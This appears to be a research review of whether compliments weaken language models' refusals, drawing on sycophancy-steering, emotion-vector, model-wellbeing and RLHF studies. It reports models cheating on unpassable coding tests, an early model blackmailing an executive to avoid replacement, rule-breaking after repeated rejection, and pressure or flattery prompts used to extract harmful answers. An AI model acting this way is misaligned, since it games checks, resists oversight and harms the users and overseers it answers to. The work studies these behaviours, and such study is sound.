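The largest model trained with this method at β = 5 gave sycophantic answers to 131 of 400 test prompts, compared with 345 after ordinary fine-tuning, a drop of 53.5 percentage points. A negative β made models more sycophantic, as the explanation predicts.

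Refusals hardly changed. The same version of the largest model refused 242 of 296 plainly worded harmful requests, up from 237 after ordinary fine-tuning, a rise of 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. The models trained to be extra sycophantic refused about as often as those with ordinary fine-tuning, though the smallest refused slightly less.

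Even the 1.7-point gain may be unrelated to sycophancy. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random features in each model. At low strengths, these features affected sycophancy much less consistently than the feature they had originally selected, but some increased refusals by as much or more.

The LLM judge in this experiment counted excessive flattery, approval-seeking and validation as sycophancy, so a model could have become much less gushing without becoming much less likely to accept a false claim. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows that a general scale can favour the obvious signs. Across its seven levels of sycophancy, overt flattery rose more steeply than conformity to the user's beliefs.

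Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between sycophancy and refusal in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They used the technique on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It reduced sycophancy in all three, but safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, while compliance with unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another.

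Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers containing made-up facts and added a direction for making things up. The success rate of harmful requests fell by 39 to 85 points, although the models still made things up at least 70% of the time. A direction can therefore affect refusals much more than the trait it is named after. They trained each model only once at each setting, so small differences may be due to chance, but differences this large probably aren't.

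### Refusing under social pressure

Plain requests may be a poor test of whether a model is eager to please, because they give it little opportunity to please the user. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the 296 harmful requests with a few sentences of social pressure added at the end. This table shows the share of requests that each version of the models refused.

| Model | Version | Plain request | With pressure |
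|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Original | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| | Sycophantic fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| | Same, with direction added | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Original | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| | Sycophantic fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| | Same, with direction added | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | Original | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| | Sycophantic fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| | Same, with direction added | 85.8% | 90.5% |

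Sycophantic fine-tuning reduced refusals under pressure by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 percentage points in the three models, from smallest to largest. Adding the direction during training raised refusals by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points compared with fine-tuning without it. As a result, the smallest model refused more often than it had before fine-tuning.

Pressure made all three original models more likely to refuse, perhaps because an appeal not to refuse is itself suspicious. After sycophantic fine-tuning, it made the two larger models less likely to refuse. In the 35B model, pressure raised refusals by 3 points before the fine-tuning and lowered them by 16 points afterward. This is the best evidence so far for a general eagerness to please, since training a model to flatter and validate people also made it yield to social pressure.

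However, this isn't evidence about praise alone. The researchers wrote four pressure messages, based on praise, trust, dependence and disappointment, and paired each request with only one. They don't report results for each message separately, and with about 74 requests per message, those results would be imprecise.

In the praise message, the user says that the model is the only assistant who understands them, but also asks it to trust their judgement and tells it not to lecture or refuse. A model trained to give users what they want might just be following the last instruction. Testing the same message without the compliment would show whether the praise itself affects the model's response.

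Comparing the 26.4-point recovery under pressure with the 1.7-point gain on plain requests also overstates the contrast, because the first figure comes from training with β = 30 and the second from β = 5. At β = 30, refusals of plain requests rose by 5.4 points, which is still far less than 26.4. In the 2B model, the version that did better under pressure improved even more on plain requests, by 33.8 points, so whatever helped that model was not specific to social pressure.

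It is also unclear whether reducing sycophancy caused the recovery. The researchers didn't test the random features under pressure, and at high strengths some of them reduced sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the chosen feature did. Almost any strong disturbance during training might have stopped the model from fully learning the sycophantic answers, and so preserved its refusals.

When Wang and colleagues tested their revised training recipes, adding the direction reduced harmful answers under pressure by 12 to 23 points among requests that both versions of a model refused when plainly worded. The intervals exclude zero, but they cover variation between requests. The researchers used a single random seed, so training the models again could produce different results. They also describe the recipes as exploratory, and a test with settings chosen in advance would be more convincing.

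### The missing comparison

Agreeing with false claims and praising users are probably separate behaviours, at least in the models that researchers have steered. There is also fairly good evidence that sycophancy is separate from ordinary refusals, because two teams greatly reduced sycophancy without consistently improving refusals. These results don't fit a completely general eagerness to please, which would make all these behaviours rise and fall together.

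A model that readily flatters users may also yield easily to praise, even if it rarely agrees with a user's wrong sum. Wang and colleagues' results make it plausible that flattering people and yielding to pressure are connected, but no study has shown that a model's sycophancy predicts how it responds to a compliment.

To test this, researchers could study the same model before and after training that reduces its sycophancy. They would compare each version's compliance after a compliment with its compliance after a matched control, using a two-by-two design that crosses praise with a stated opinion to separate their effects. Suppose a compliment initially raises compliance from 19% to 26%, as in the 2026 Wharton study, and the training halves the model's agreement with false claims. The 7-point effect should also shrink, perhaps to 3.5 points, if both behaviors come from one trait, but stay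 near 7 if they are separate. Researchers would need more than 4,000 independent conversations in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

They could also run the experiment in reverse, training a model to ignore compliments and checking whether it then agrees with fewer false claims. A change in both experiments would be strong evidence for a shared cause. If only one showed a change, a simpler explanation might be that one kind of training covers more situations than the other.

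## What happens inside a model when it is praised?

Praise might weaken a model's refusal in two steps. It would first produce a positive internal state, something like a good mood, and that state would then make the model more likely to agree and less likely to refuse. A "state" here means a pattern of activations, whether or not the model feels anything.

There is much more evidence that a model's internal states affect its behavior than that praise produces those states. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more sycophantic when researchers strengthened its internal directions for happiness, love and calm. But when the same model received one lavish compliment, it called the compliment inaccurate and uncomfortable. None of the studies below traced the effect of a compliment through an internal state to a granted request.

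### Finding emotions in a model's activations

The research on Claude comes from its developer, Anthropic. The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which came to more than 205,000 stories across all the words. Every story had a character who felt the emotion, but the researchers told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through thoughts, actions and circumstances.

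The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average to get a direction called an emotion vector.

The researchers also recorded activations on dialogues with no emotional content. Emotion couldn't explain how these activations varied, so they removed the main directions of that variation from every vector.

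The vectors respond to what a message means as well as to how cheerful it sounds, so a warm message doesn't necessarily put the model in a positive state. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, even though the user sounded just as happy.

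The model also distinguishes the user's emotion from the emotion of its own reply. Anthropic wrote eight messages in which the two should differ, such as one from a user who had proudly put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message barely correlated (0.11) with their values at the colon after "Assistant", the last thing the model processes before replying. The values at the colon correlated strongly with the emotional content of the reply (0.87). A test of praise should therefore measure the vectors at the colon, because their values on the compliment itself may show only that the user sounds pleased.

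### Does a positive state make a model more accommodating?

Anthropic steered the model with these vectors and scored its replies for sycophancy and for harshness, meaning unnecessary criticism or negativity. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the replies more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made the replies less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting as a test. Adding the "loving" vector made it encourage the belief: "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention." Subtracting that vector made it reject the belief more bluntly than it had without steering. Subtracting the "calm" vector made it swear at the user, diagnose a breakdown and demand that they see a psychiatrist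 immediately.

A developer therefore can't fix sycophancy just by suppressing warmth. Anthropic suggests aiming for the manner of a trusted adviser, who can disagree kindly.

Steering a model toward a positive state can also reduce some bad behaviour. Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. Claude cheated about 65% of the time with the "calm" vector strongly suppressed and about 10% of the time with it strongly boosted. In a fictional scenario, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of runs without steering and in none with "calm" added. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail. If praise did make a model happier or calmer, it might make the model too agreeable with users but less likely to cheat or threaten anyone.

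Sycophancy is also different from granting a harmful request. Wang and colleagues greatly reduced sycophancy in Qwen models with little consistent effect on refusals of plain requests, so a state that increases sycophancy may not affect refusals. In Anthropic's one example involving a refusal, researchers asked Claude to describe what it is like to help someone defraud elderly people, and added the "blissful" vector while it processed the words describing the fraud. Claude still refused at a strength of 0.1, a tenth of the typical activation size, but at 0.3 it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity".

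But at 0.5, the reply was about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud. Anthropic warns that strong steering may confuse the model or degrade its perception of the input. Claude may have stopped refusing at 0.3 because it no longer properly recognised the fraud, and an ordinary compliment is unlikely to cause that.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, ran a larger test with images instead of vectors. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the Center's work, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps to make a model prefer the image more and more. The results still look like noise to people, but models ranked these "euphoric" images above at least 97% of the written descriptions in a set that included "cancer is cured". The researchers made "dysphoric" images by the opposite process.

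Models then received unsafe requests, with a euphoric image as a reward, a dysphoric one as a threat, or a neutral one as a control. They complied most often in the euphoric condition and least often in the dysphoric one. The effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points, and in most cases less than 5.

That is roughly the size of the 7-point effect of praise in the 2026 Wharton study, but the similarity may be a coincidence. A model could respond to a promised reward as an incentive without being in a better mood. The images were also about as extreme as the researchers could make them. If an image a model prefers to a cure for cancer typically changes compliance by less than 5 points, the much milder state a compliment might produce should have an even smaller effect. The Wharton result would then need another explanation, such as a label or an implied precedent.

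### Does praise produce a positive state?

Anthropic's best-known example suggests that praise can have the opposite effect. A user told the model that it was the most intelligent, thoughtful and wise AI they had ever encountered and "basically perfect", then asked how it received this. Anthropic compared the vectors at the colon in the base model with those in the model after post-training. Post-training lowered "jubilant", "exuberant" and "ecstatic" and raised "vulnerable", "uneasy" and "troubled".

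The replies changed too. The base model wrote that it was flattered but didn't think it was perfect, while the finished model called the description inaccurate and wrote that such praise "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable".

This is a comparison of two models, though, when the question needs a comparison of two messages. It shows what post-training did to the response to praise, but not what praise did to either model. Suppose the "jubilant" vector had a value of 8 in the base model after the compliment and 2 after a neutral message, and that post-training lowered both by 3, to 5 and −1. The finished model would be less jubilant than the base model after praise, yet the compliment would still raise its value by 6. (These numbers are invented.)

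Post-training changed the vectors in much the same way on neutral questions as on emotionally charged ones (a correlation of 0.90), although the changes were somewhat smaller. Claude became more reflective and gloomy in general, so its unease about the compliment might reflect its usual manner more than a special defence against flattery.

The compliment was also extreme and came with a question about how the model received it, which is close to asking for a statement about feelings. An ordinary compliment, such as "great summary, now do the next chapter", includes no such request and might produce a different pattern.

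Another of Anthropic's examples fits the proposed chain better. A user was excessively excited to be talking to an AI, and the model replied warmly. The "happy" vector was active on both messages, while "loving" and "proud" were active mainly on the reply. However, the researchers chose this conversation from those that activated a vector most strongly, so it doesn't show what usually happens. The reply was also warm, and warm text would activate these vectors whatever had prompted it.

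Some evidence also suggests that a model doesn't simply take on a user's good mood. Anthropic found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for the emotions of the other person in the conversation. If cheerful users made the model cheerful, the vectors for a happy user should resemble those for a happy reply. But across all the emotions, Anthropic found no meaningful relationship between how positive the other person's emotion was and how positive the speaker's most similar emotions were (a correlation of 0.07).

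The relationship for intensity was negative (−0.47), so the vector for an excited partner tended to resemble those for calmer emotions in the speaker. Gushing praise might therefore make a model calmer instead of happier. That could still increase sycophancy, since adding the "calm" vector did. But these figures describe how similar the vectors are, and Anthropic didn't test whether praise follows the same pattern.

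### Thanks, kindness and jailbreaks

Anthropic also had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as chess players are rated by whom they beat. Being thanked came seventh, though being praised wasn't on the list. The last column below shows how active the "blissful" vector was while the model read each activity's description.

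| Activity | Elo rating | "Blissful" activity |
|---|---|---|
| Openly admitting uncertainty or possible error | 2885 | 0.004 |
| Being trusted with something important | 2465 | 0.009 |
| Being genuinely thanked for its help | 2334 | 0.022 |
| Being corrected after a mistake | 1833 | 0.008 |
| Being criticised for a response it thought was good | 1385 | 0.000 |
| Doing work it finds genuinely boring | 1159 | 0.023 |
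| Being treated purely as a tool, without acknowledgement | 984 | −0.006 |

Claude clearly ranked thanks above criticism, and the "blissful" vector was more active for thanks. But the vector was just as active for boring work, which Claude ranked far lower. Boring work is an exception, since the vector's activity and the ratings were strongly correlated (0.71) across all 64 activities, but it shows that a single value may not reflect how much the model likes something. Claude was also choosing between descriptions of activities, and nobody was thanking it at the time.

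The steering results are stronger evidence that these vectors influence choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. A positive state can therefore increase the model's preference for an option. If a compliment produced such a state and it carried over to the next request, it might increase the model's preference for that request too.

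The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) uses a broader measure called functional wellbeing, meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being that can have welfare. Williams (2026) describes the method in *Do bots feel bad?*, a critical review of this research. The Center's researchers put two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They tested 56 models, though some experiments covered fewer.

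From many such choices, they gave each conversation an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. In a model of this kind, the probability that conversation A beats conversation B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads were 1, a conversation with a value one point higher would win about 76% of the time. The researchers also located a zero point, so a negative score means that the model treats a conversation as bad and not merely as worse than another.

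| Kind of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Violent threats by the user | −1.33 |
| A user in crisis | −1.34 |
| Attempted jailbreak | −1.63 |

The Center states that AIs "are happier when you thank them" and that kindness raises their wellbeing. But it published scores for 18 kinds of conversation, and being thanked isn't one of them. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* points out that the +2.30 score is for conversations such as one in which a user shares the news that they got into medical school, though it is easy to mistake for the effect of gratitude. Sharing good news, thanking the model and praising it are different things, so the published scores don't show how much a "thank you" or a compliment adds to an otherwise identical conversation.

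The score for jailbreaks matters more for the proposed chain. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, scored lowest, below even a user in crisis. Someone who flatters a model to get a forbidden answer is attempting a jailbreak, so the flattery may improve the model's state while the request makes it much worse. In two of Anthropic's examples, the "angry" vector became active when Claude considered a request to exploit young gamblers and when it refused to help make products addictive to children. A good mood that depends on a friendly conversation may disappear as soon as the user asks for something harmful.

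### When users reject a model's work

Researchers know more about the effects of rejection than of praise. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, without steering it. The rejections raised several indicators of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. Its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points.

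Another explanation besides frustration is that a rejection shows the model its method isn't working, which gives it a reason to look for help elsewhere even if nothing resembling an emotion is involved. Jhaveri and colleagues trained a version of Gemma on solutions in which it narrated its own work, then gave the original and trained versions the same history of rejections. The trained version showed less frustration and broke fewer rules. Since both versions had received the same information, that information alone can't explain the difference. But the training might have reduced both frustration and rule-breaking without one causing the other.

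Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that safety tests, which usually begin with a fresh conversation, could miss both the cheating that follows failure and problems "characteristic of high states, such as sycophancy and compliance". The second suggestion almost exactly matches the proposed chain, but the experiments they report concern rejection and frustration. They didn't show that praise or success makes Gemma more compliant.

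The effect of rejection also doesn't imply that praise has an equal and opposite effect. Results looked symmetrical in the Center for AI Safety's image experiment, where compliance was highest in the euphoric condition and lowest in the dysphoric one. But in Anthropic's blackmail test, "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. A direct test would give Gemma the same problems with three kinds of feedback: rejection, a plain "correct", and "correct, you're brilliant at this". Any difference between the last two would be due to praise, because both tell the model that it succeeded.

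Jhaveri and colleagues also find that ordinary messages produce weaker states in a model than researchers produce by steering. In one study they review, steering along a "pain" direction raised the share of choices that harmed the user from 0–4% to 25–75%. Ordinary messages that activated the same direction never led the model to choose the harmful option. The same could be true of praise. Anthropic showed that steering a model strongly toward "loving" increases sycophancy, but a compliment might activate "loving" only a tiny fraction as much.

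### Can the state outlast the compliment?

Even if praise produces a positive state, that state must last until the model handles the request to affect its response. A person's mood can last for hours, but Anthropic found no sign of a lasting mood in Claude. The emotion vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers also looked for a direction that continuously represented a character's emotion, but found none that worked reliably on ordinary text.

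Earlier messages can affect later ones because a model refers back to earlier text as it writes. Anthropic gave Claude two versions of a message about planning a party for a tenth wedding anniversary. One said things had been "really good" between the couple and the other said "really hard", but both then described the party identically. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stayed higher in the good version throughout the description, and the gap was large at the colon before the reply. A compliment followed by a request could work the same way, and this design would be a good way to test praise because only one word differs between versions.

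*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) shows that such a trace can influence a choice even when it isn't visible in the text. Valence is how good or bad a state is. Berg and Kaiser contrasted passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and serenity, with passages about unpleasant ones, such as distress and dread, to get a single direction running from bad to good.

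In their main experiment, a model visited two meaningless places, with names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each and wrote a few sentences on each visit. The researchers steered it in only one zone, then switched the steering off and asked it which zone to continue in. Models tended to choose the zone where the steering had been positive.

The obvious explanation is that steering made the model write nicer things about that zone and the model later read them. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the passages without steering. They then had it process the finished text again, adding the direction only during the passages about one zone. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them, in what engineers call a key-value cache. The visible text was now the same in every condition, and only the cache differed. The researchers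 measured the model's preference as

*m* = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

and subtracted the value of *m* for an unsteered cache. The remaining effect grew with the strength of the steering, and random directions had much smaller effects. Five of the seven open-weight models showed this robustly, while Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B didn't.

A positive state can therefore leave a hidden trace that makes an option more attractive several messages later, which removes one objection to the proposed chain from praise to behavior. But the state came from steering rather than praise, and the models chose between places without having to decide whether to help or refuse.

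The trace seems to record that the zone was good, rather than how the model itself was doing there. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and steering had an equal effect on the model's predictions about which zone a stranger would choose. By analogy, a compliment might make a model treat the user or the conversation as pleasant, which is closer to the liking explanation in human psychology than to the mood explanation.

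Berg and Kaiser also let one model, OLMo 2 32B, control its own steering. It regularly removed negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger, but it didn't tend to add positive steering. This is a little evidence against the idea that models grant requests to get more praise, since this one didn't seek a positive state even when it could produce one directly.

Researchers could test the whole chain with existing methods. They could send a model a borderline request after a compliment and after a matched control, and record the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors at the colon. They could then repeat the test while holding those vectors at the same level in both conditions. If this shrank a 7-point effect, like the one in the 2026 Wharton study, to 2 points, the state would account for about 5 of the 7 points. If the effect stayed at 7 points, praise would be working some other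 way. The researchers could also add to the control only as much of each vector as the compliment produced, which would avoid unrealistically strong steering.

### What do these measures show?

Calling these patterns happiness or wellbeing is controversial. Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, accepts that researchers have found internal states that affect behaviour, but questions whether these states function as pleasant and unpleasant feelings do in people. Williams argues that researchers haven't tested important features of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) in language models, and that their experiments don't adequately distinguish it from preferences, value judgements, attributions of feeling, and role-play.

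A model might rate a conversation with thanks highly for several reasons. It might prefer such conversations because thanks usually follow a successful task. It might judge that gratitude is good, as a person can approve of a charity without enjoying it. Claude's favourite of the 64 activities was admitting uncertainty, which sounds more like something it values on principle than something it enjoys. The model might also work out how the assistant in the transcript would feel, as a reader does with a character in a novel. Or it might play the part of an assistant who likes to be thanked.

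The third explanation is especially hard to rule out for the Center for AI Safety's method, because the model hadn't taken part in the conversations it was comparing. The researchers' main defence is that different measures agree, and that the agreement is stronger in larger models. Across 42 models, the choices between conversations correlated with separate ratings of happiness on a seven-point scale, but only moderately (0.47 on average). The euphoric images are better evidence that the measures are connected. The researchers designed them using only the models' choices, yet the images also raised the models' happiness ratings from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made their writing more positive. But a model that was just good at reading characters might show the same agreement, since it would answer consistently about a character it judged to be happy.

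A model's self-reports can't settle what happens inside it when it is praised. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that language models do not report pain states that researchers inject into them. A model can therefore fail to report a state it has, and post-training can also teach it to describe states it doesn't have. Claude's statement that praise made it uncomfortable is good evidence of how it talks after praise, but weak evidence of anything else.

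However, a state can change behaviour whether or not the model feels or mentions it. When Anthropic steered Claude with the "desperate" vector on the impossible programming tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time at the most negative setting and about 70% at the most positive. Its written reasoning showed no clear signs of desperation. Anthropic calls such patterns functional emotions and says they don't imply any subjective experience, but the effect on behaviour is what matters to someone who wants to know whether a compliment will get a request granted.

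The dispute affects whether we should expect praise for someone else to change what a model does. Such praise should do little if a compliment works by changing how the model represents its own situation, but should work almost as well as praise for the model if a compliment only sets a pleasant scene. Anthropic found that Claude uses the same vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters, and Berg and Kaiser found that the effect of a good zone extended to other people. Both results favour the pleasant-scene explanation.

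In the 2025 Wharton experiment, however, admiring the model worked much better than admiring humans. A pleasant scene can't easily explain that gap, unless admiring humans in general makes the conversation much less warm than complimenting the model does.

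## How could training give a model a weakness for praise?

Training could give a model a weakness for praise in at least two ways. The model could learn from human writing that help tends to follow a compliment, or post-training could reward it for giving in to friendly users. Researchers have measured how agreement with users develops during training, but apparently not how responses to compliments develop, so both explanations remain untested for praise.

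### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model reviews a weak cover letter and something in the process favours flattery. That could mean any of the following:

- The reward model scores flattering answers highly. It gives "What a superb letter!" a higher score than an accurate list of faults.
- The assistant seeks approval. It gives whichever verdict it expects the user, or the program grading it, to like.
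- The assistant yields when praised. It lists the faults for most users, but tells a user who has complimented its editing that the letter is ready.

Each can occur without the others. Training on scores that favor flattery might make an assistant gush over every letter, and then a compliment from the user would make no difference to its answer. An approval-seeking assistant would be harsh with a user who wanted harsh criticism, even if that user had praised it first. And an assistant could yield to praise because of patterns in its pretraining text, even if no reward model had scored its answers.

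Each fault also needs its own test. Testers examine a reward model by keeping the user's message the same and varying the answer. They detect approval-seeking by varying what the model believes will win approval, and yielding by varying only the compliment. Most of the evidence about training comes from the first two kinds of test, so it is only indirect evidence about yielding.

### Learning from human text

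Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think the most plausible explanation starts with human writing. People in books and on social media defer to experts, return favours and go easier on members of their own group, and a model that learns to predict such text picks up these patterns. Annotators then reward polite and cooperative answers, which may strengthen the patterns. People in these texts may also be more helpful after a compliment, though praise isn't among the team's examples.

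Compliments and answers could go together in training text even if people weren't giving in to flattery. On a programming forum, someone who writes "Great tutorial! How would I do this with two files?" has read the tutorial and asked an answerable question. Such questions probably get more replies than average, whether or not the tutorial's author enjoyed the compliment. A text predictor would learn only that compliments and answers go together, so praise might also make it more likely to answer a request that nobody should answer.

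If this explanation is right, a base model, which has had no post-training, should already respond to compliments, and so should the human characters it writes. In a story where a customer praises a mechanic and then asks for a favour, the model should have the mechanic agree more often than if the customer had made a neutral remark. If the effect appeared only for AI assistants, and only after post-training, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

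### Comparing models before and after post-training

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for such a test, although it covers wrong suggestions and not praise. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five lineages, each with a base model and at least one post-trained descendant. Some prompts added a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B."

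Counting changed answers can mislead here, because post-training makes models much more certain of their answers. Yao and colleagues therefore measured how far a suggestion moved the model, which they call its push:

push = log(*p*_own / *p*_suggested) without the suggestion − log(*p*_own / *p*_suggested) with it

Here *p*_own is the probability of the model's original answer and *p*_suggested that of the suggested one. Suppose a base model gives them 60% and 30%. The log of that ratio is about 0.7, so a push of 2 changes the answer. After post-training the figures might be 98% and 1%, with a log ratio of 4.6, and the same push would change nothing. The second model looks more resistant, although the suggestion moved it just as far. (These figures are invented.)

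Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others. The researchers selected ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim influenced the model more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across five pairs of base and released models and four sets of questions, the two models in each pair agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases.

The result was different when the user challenged an answer in conversation by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

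Praise might resemble either of these. A compliment in the same message as a request is like a claim in the prompt, which would suggest that the weakness comes from pretraining. A compliment that follows a refusal, with the request repeated, is more like a challenge and might work only after post-training.

Researchers could adapt the method by measuring how much a compliment shifts the log-odds that a reply starts by complying rather than refusing. This shift would be easier to compare across training stages than the compliance rate alone, which would be hard to interpret for a base model because it seldom refuses in the way an assistant does.

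However, a base model isn't a pure sample of human writing. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints (saved versions) from 30 lineages. They showed each one a short account of a moral situation, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it. The user then either disagreed or said something neutral.

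At the end of the first stage of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, disagreement made the model 24 percentage points more likely to reverse the verdict than a neutral remark did. Its developers then began mid-training, a later stage whose data included examples of instructions and answers. Within 2,000 training steps, the difference was 59 points. Anyone who tested only the finished base model might have attributed to ordinary human writing an effect that instruction data had largely produced. A fair test of whether ordinary human writing causes the effect needs a checkpoint from before mid-training.

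Huang and Cai found that in most lineages, base models already gave way to the user, and post-training then raised or lowered this tendency by a median of 11 points. Yao and colleagues instead found that base models resist a bare challenge, perhaps because they challenged correct answers that the models had chosen themselves. Huang and Cai challenged verdicts they had inserted, which a model may be less likely to defend. A test of praise in base models should therefore use more than one format.

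Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave in to pressure on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for six released models, after accounting for how each checkpoint answered without pressure. For stated disagreement, using a model's own checkpoint from the preference stage of post-training removed 85% to 98% of the remaining prediction error. Using its base model removed at most 15%, and using a different assistant made from the same base removed at most 44%. If praise works similarly, two assistants made from the same base could be equally susceptible to it on average but grant different requests after being praised.

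### Learning from examples of good answers

In post-training, models learn first from example answers and then from people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. This table shows their results, averaged over the three models.

| Behaviour | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Released model |
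|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues for a wrong one | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates users or avoids challenging them in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The third behaviour is the closest to pleasing the user socially, and nearly all of its increase came from training on example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in siding with the user's opinion, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from training on tasks with checkable answers, so human raters' tastes can't easily explain it.

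The example answers may have mattered so much partly because the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference comparisons. Yang and colleagues used an internal direction for sycophancy to score the training data. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers. High-scoring texts tended to include words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun".

The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Many of the example answers were written by larger models that had already been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced those answers indirectly. The three models also learned preferences directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, so the results may not hold for developers who use one.

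The example answers used in training could create a weakness for praise even if none of them shows a model giving in to flattery. Suppose most refusals are responses to blunt, harmful requests, while nearly all the friendly messages are harmless and get help. A model could learn to help when a message is friendly, and a compliment would then make a harmful request look more like the ones it learned to grant. This is a conjecture, but developers could check whether their data has this pattern by counting how many of the example refusals follow a compliment.

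### How a slight preference grows

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns preferences into scores. If the scores of answers A and B are *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that raters will prefer each one 50% of the time. Suppose that raters prefer a warm answer to an equally good plain one 55% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring the warm answer higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2.

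Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this process, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*k* × score)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and *k* sets how strongly training favours the score over the old behaviour. In the example, training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by (55/45)^*k*. The results below assume the assistant gave warm answers half the time before training.

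| Training pressure *k* | Share of warm answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

Training can therefore turn a preference that raters show only slightly more often than not into something the assistant does almost every time. But real answers also differ in accuracy and usefulness, which may matter more to raters and counteract that preference. Training also amplifies the preference only weakly where the old model almost always or almost never gave warm answers, because there is little variation for training to act on.

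This makes the assistant warmer with everyone, whether or not they compliment it, but doesn't make it respond to praise. If a compliment raised the score of every possible answer equally, the increase would have no effect on training, because only score differences between answers to the same message matter.

Training creates a weakness for praise only if the score favours compliance more after a compliment than without one. Suppose that raters judge answers to a borderline request. Without a compliment, they are evenly split between compliance and refusal, but after one, they prefer compliance 55% of the time. If the assistant complied half the time before training, with *k* = 10 it will still comply half the time without a compliment, but 88% of the time with one.

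If all compliant answers get one score and all refusals another, Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that

log OR after training = log OR before training + *k* × (gap with praise − gap without praise)

OR is the odds ratio for the effect of praise on compliance, and each gap is the score for complying minus the score for refusing. The effect before this stage may come from human text or example answers, and the last term is what the reward model adds. If the two gaps are equal, training leaves the odds ratio unchanged, however much it reduces compliance overall.

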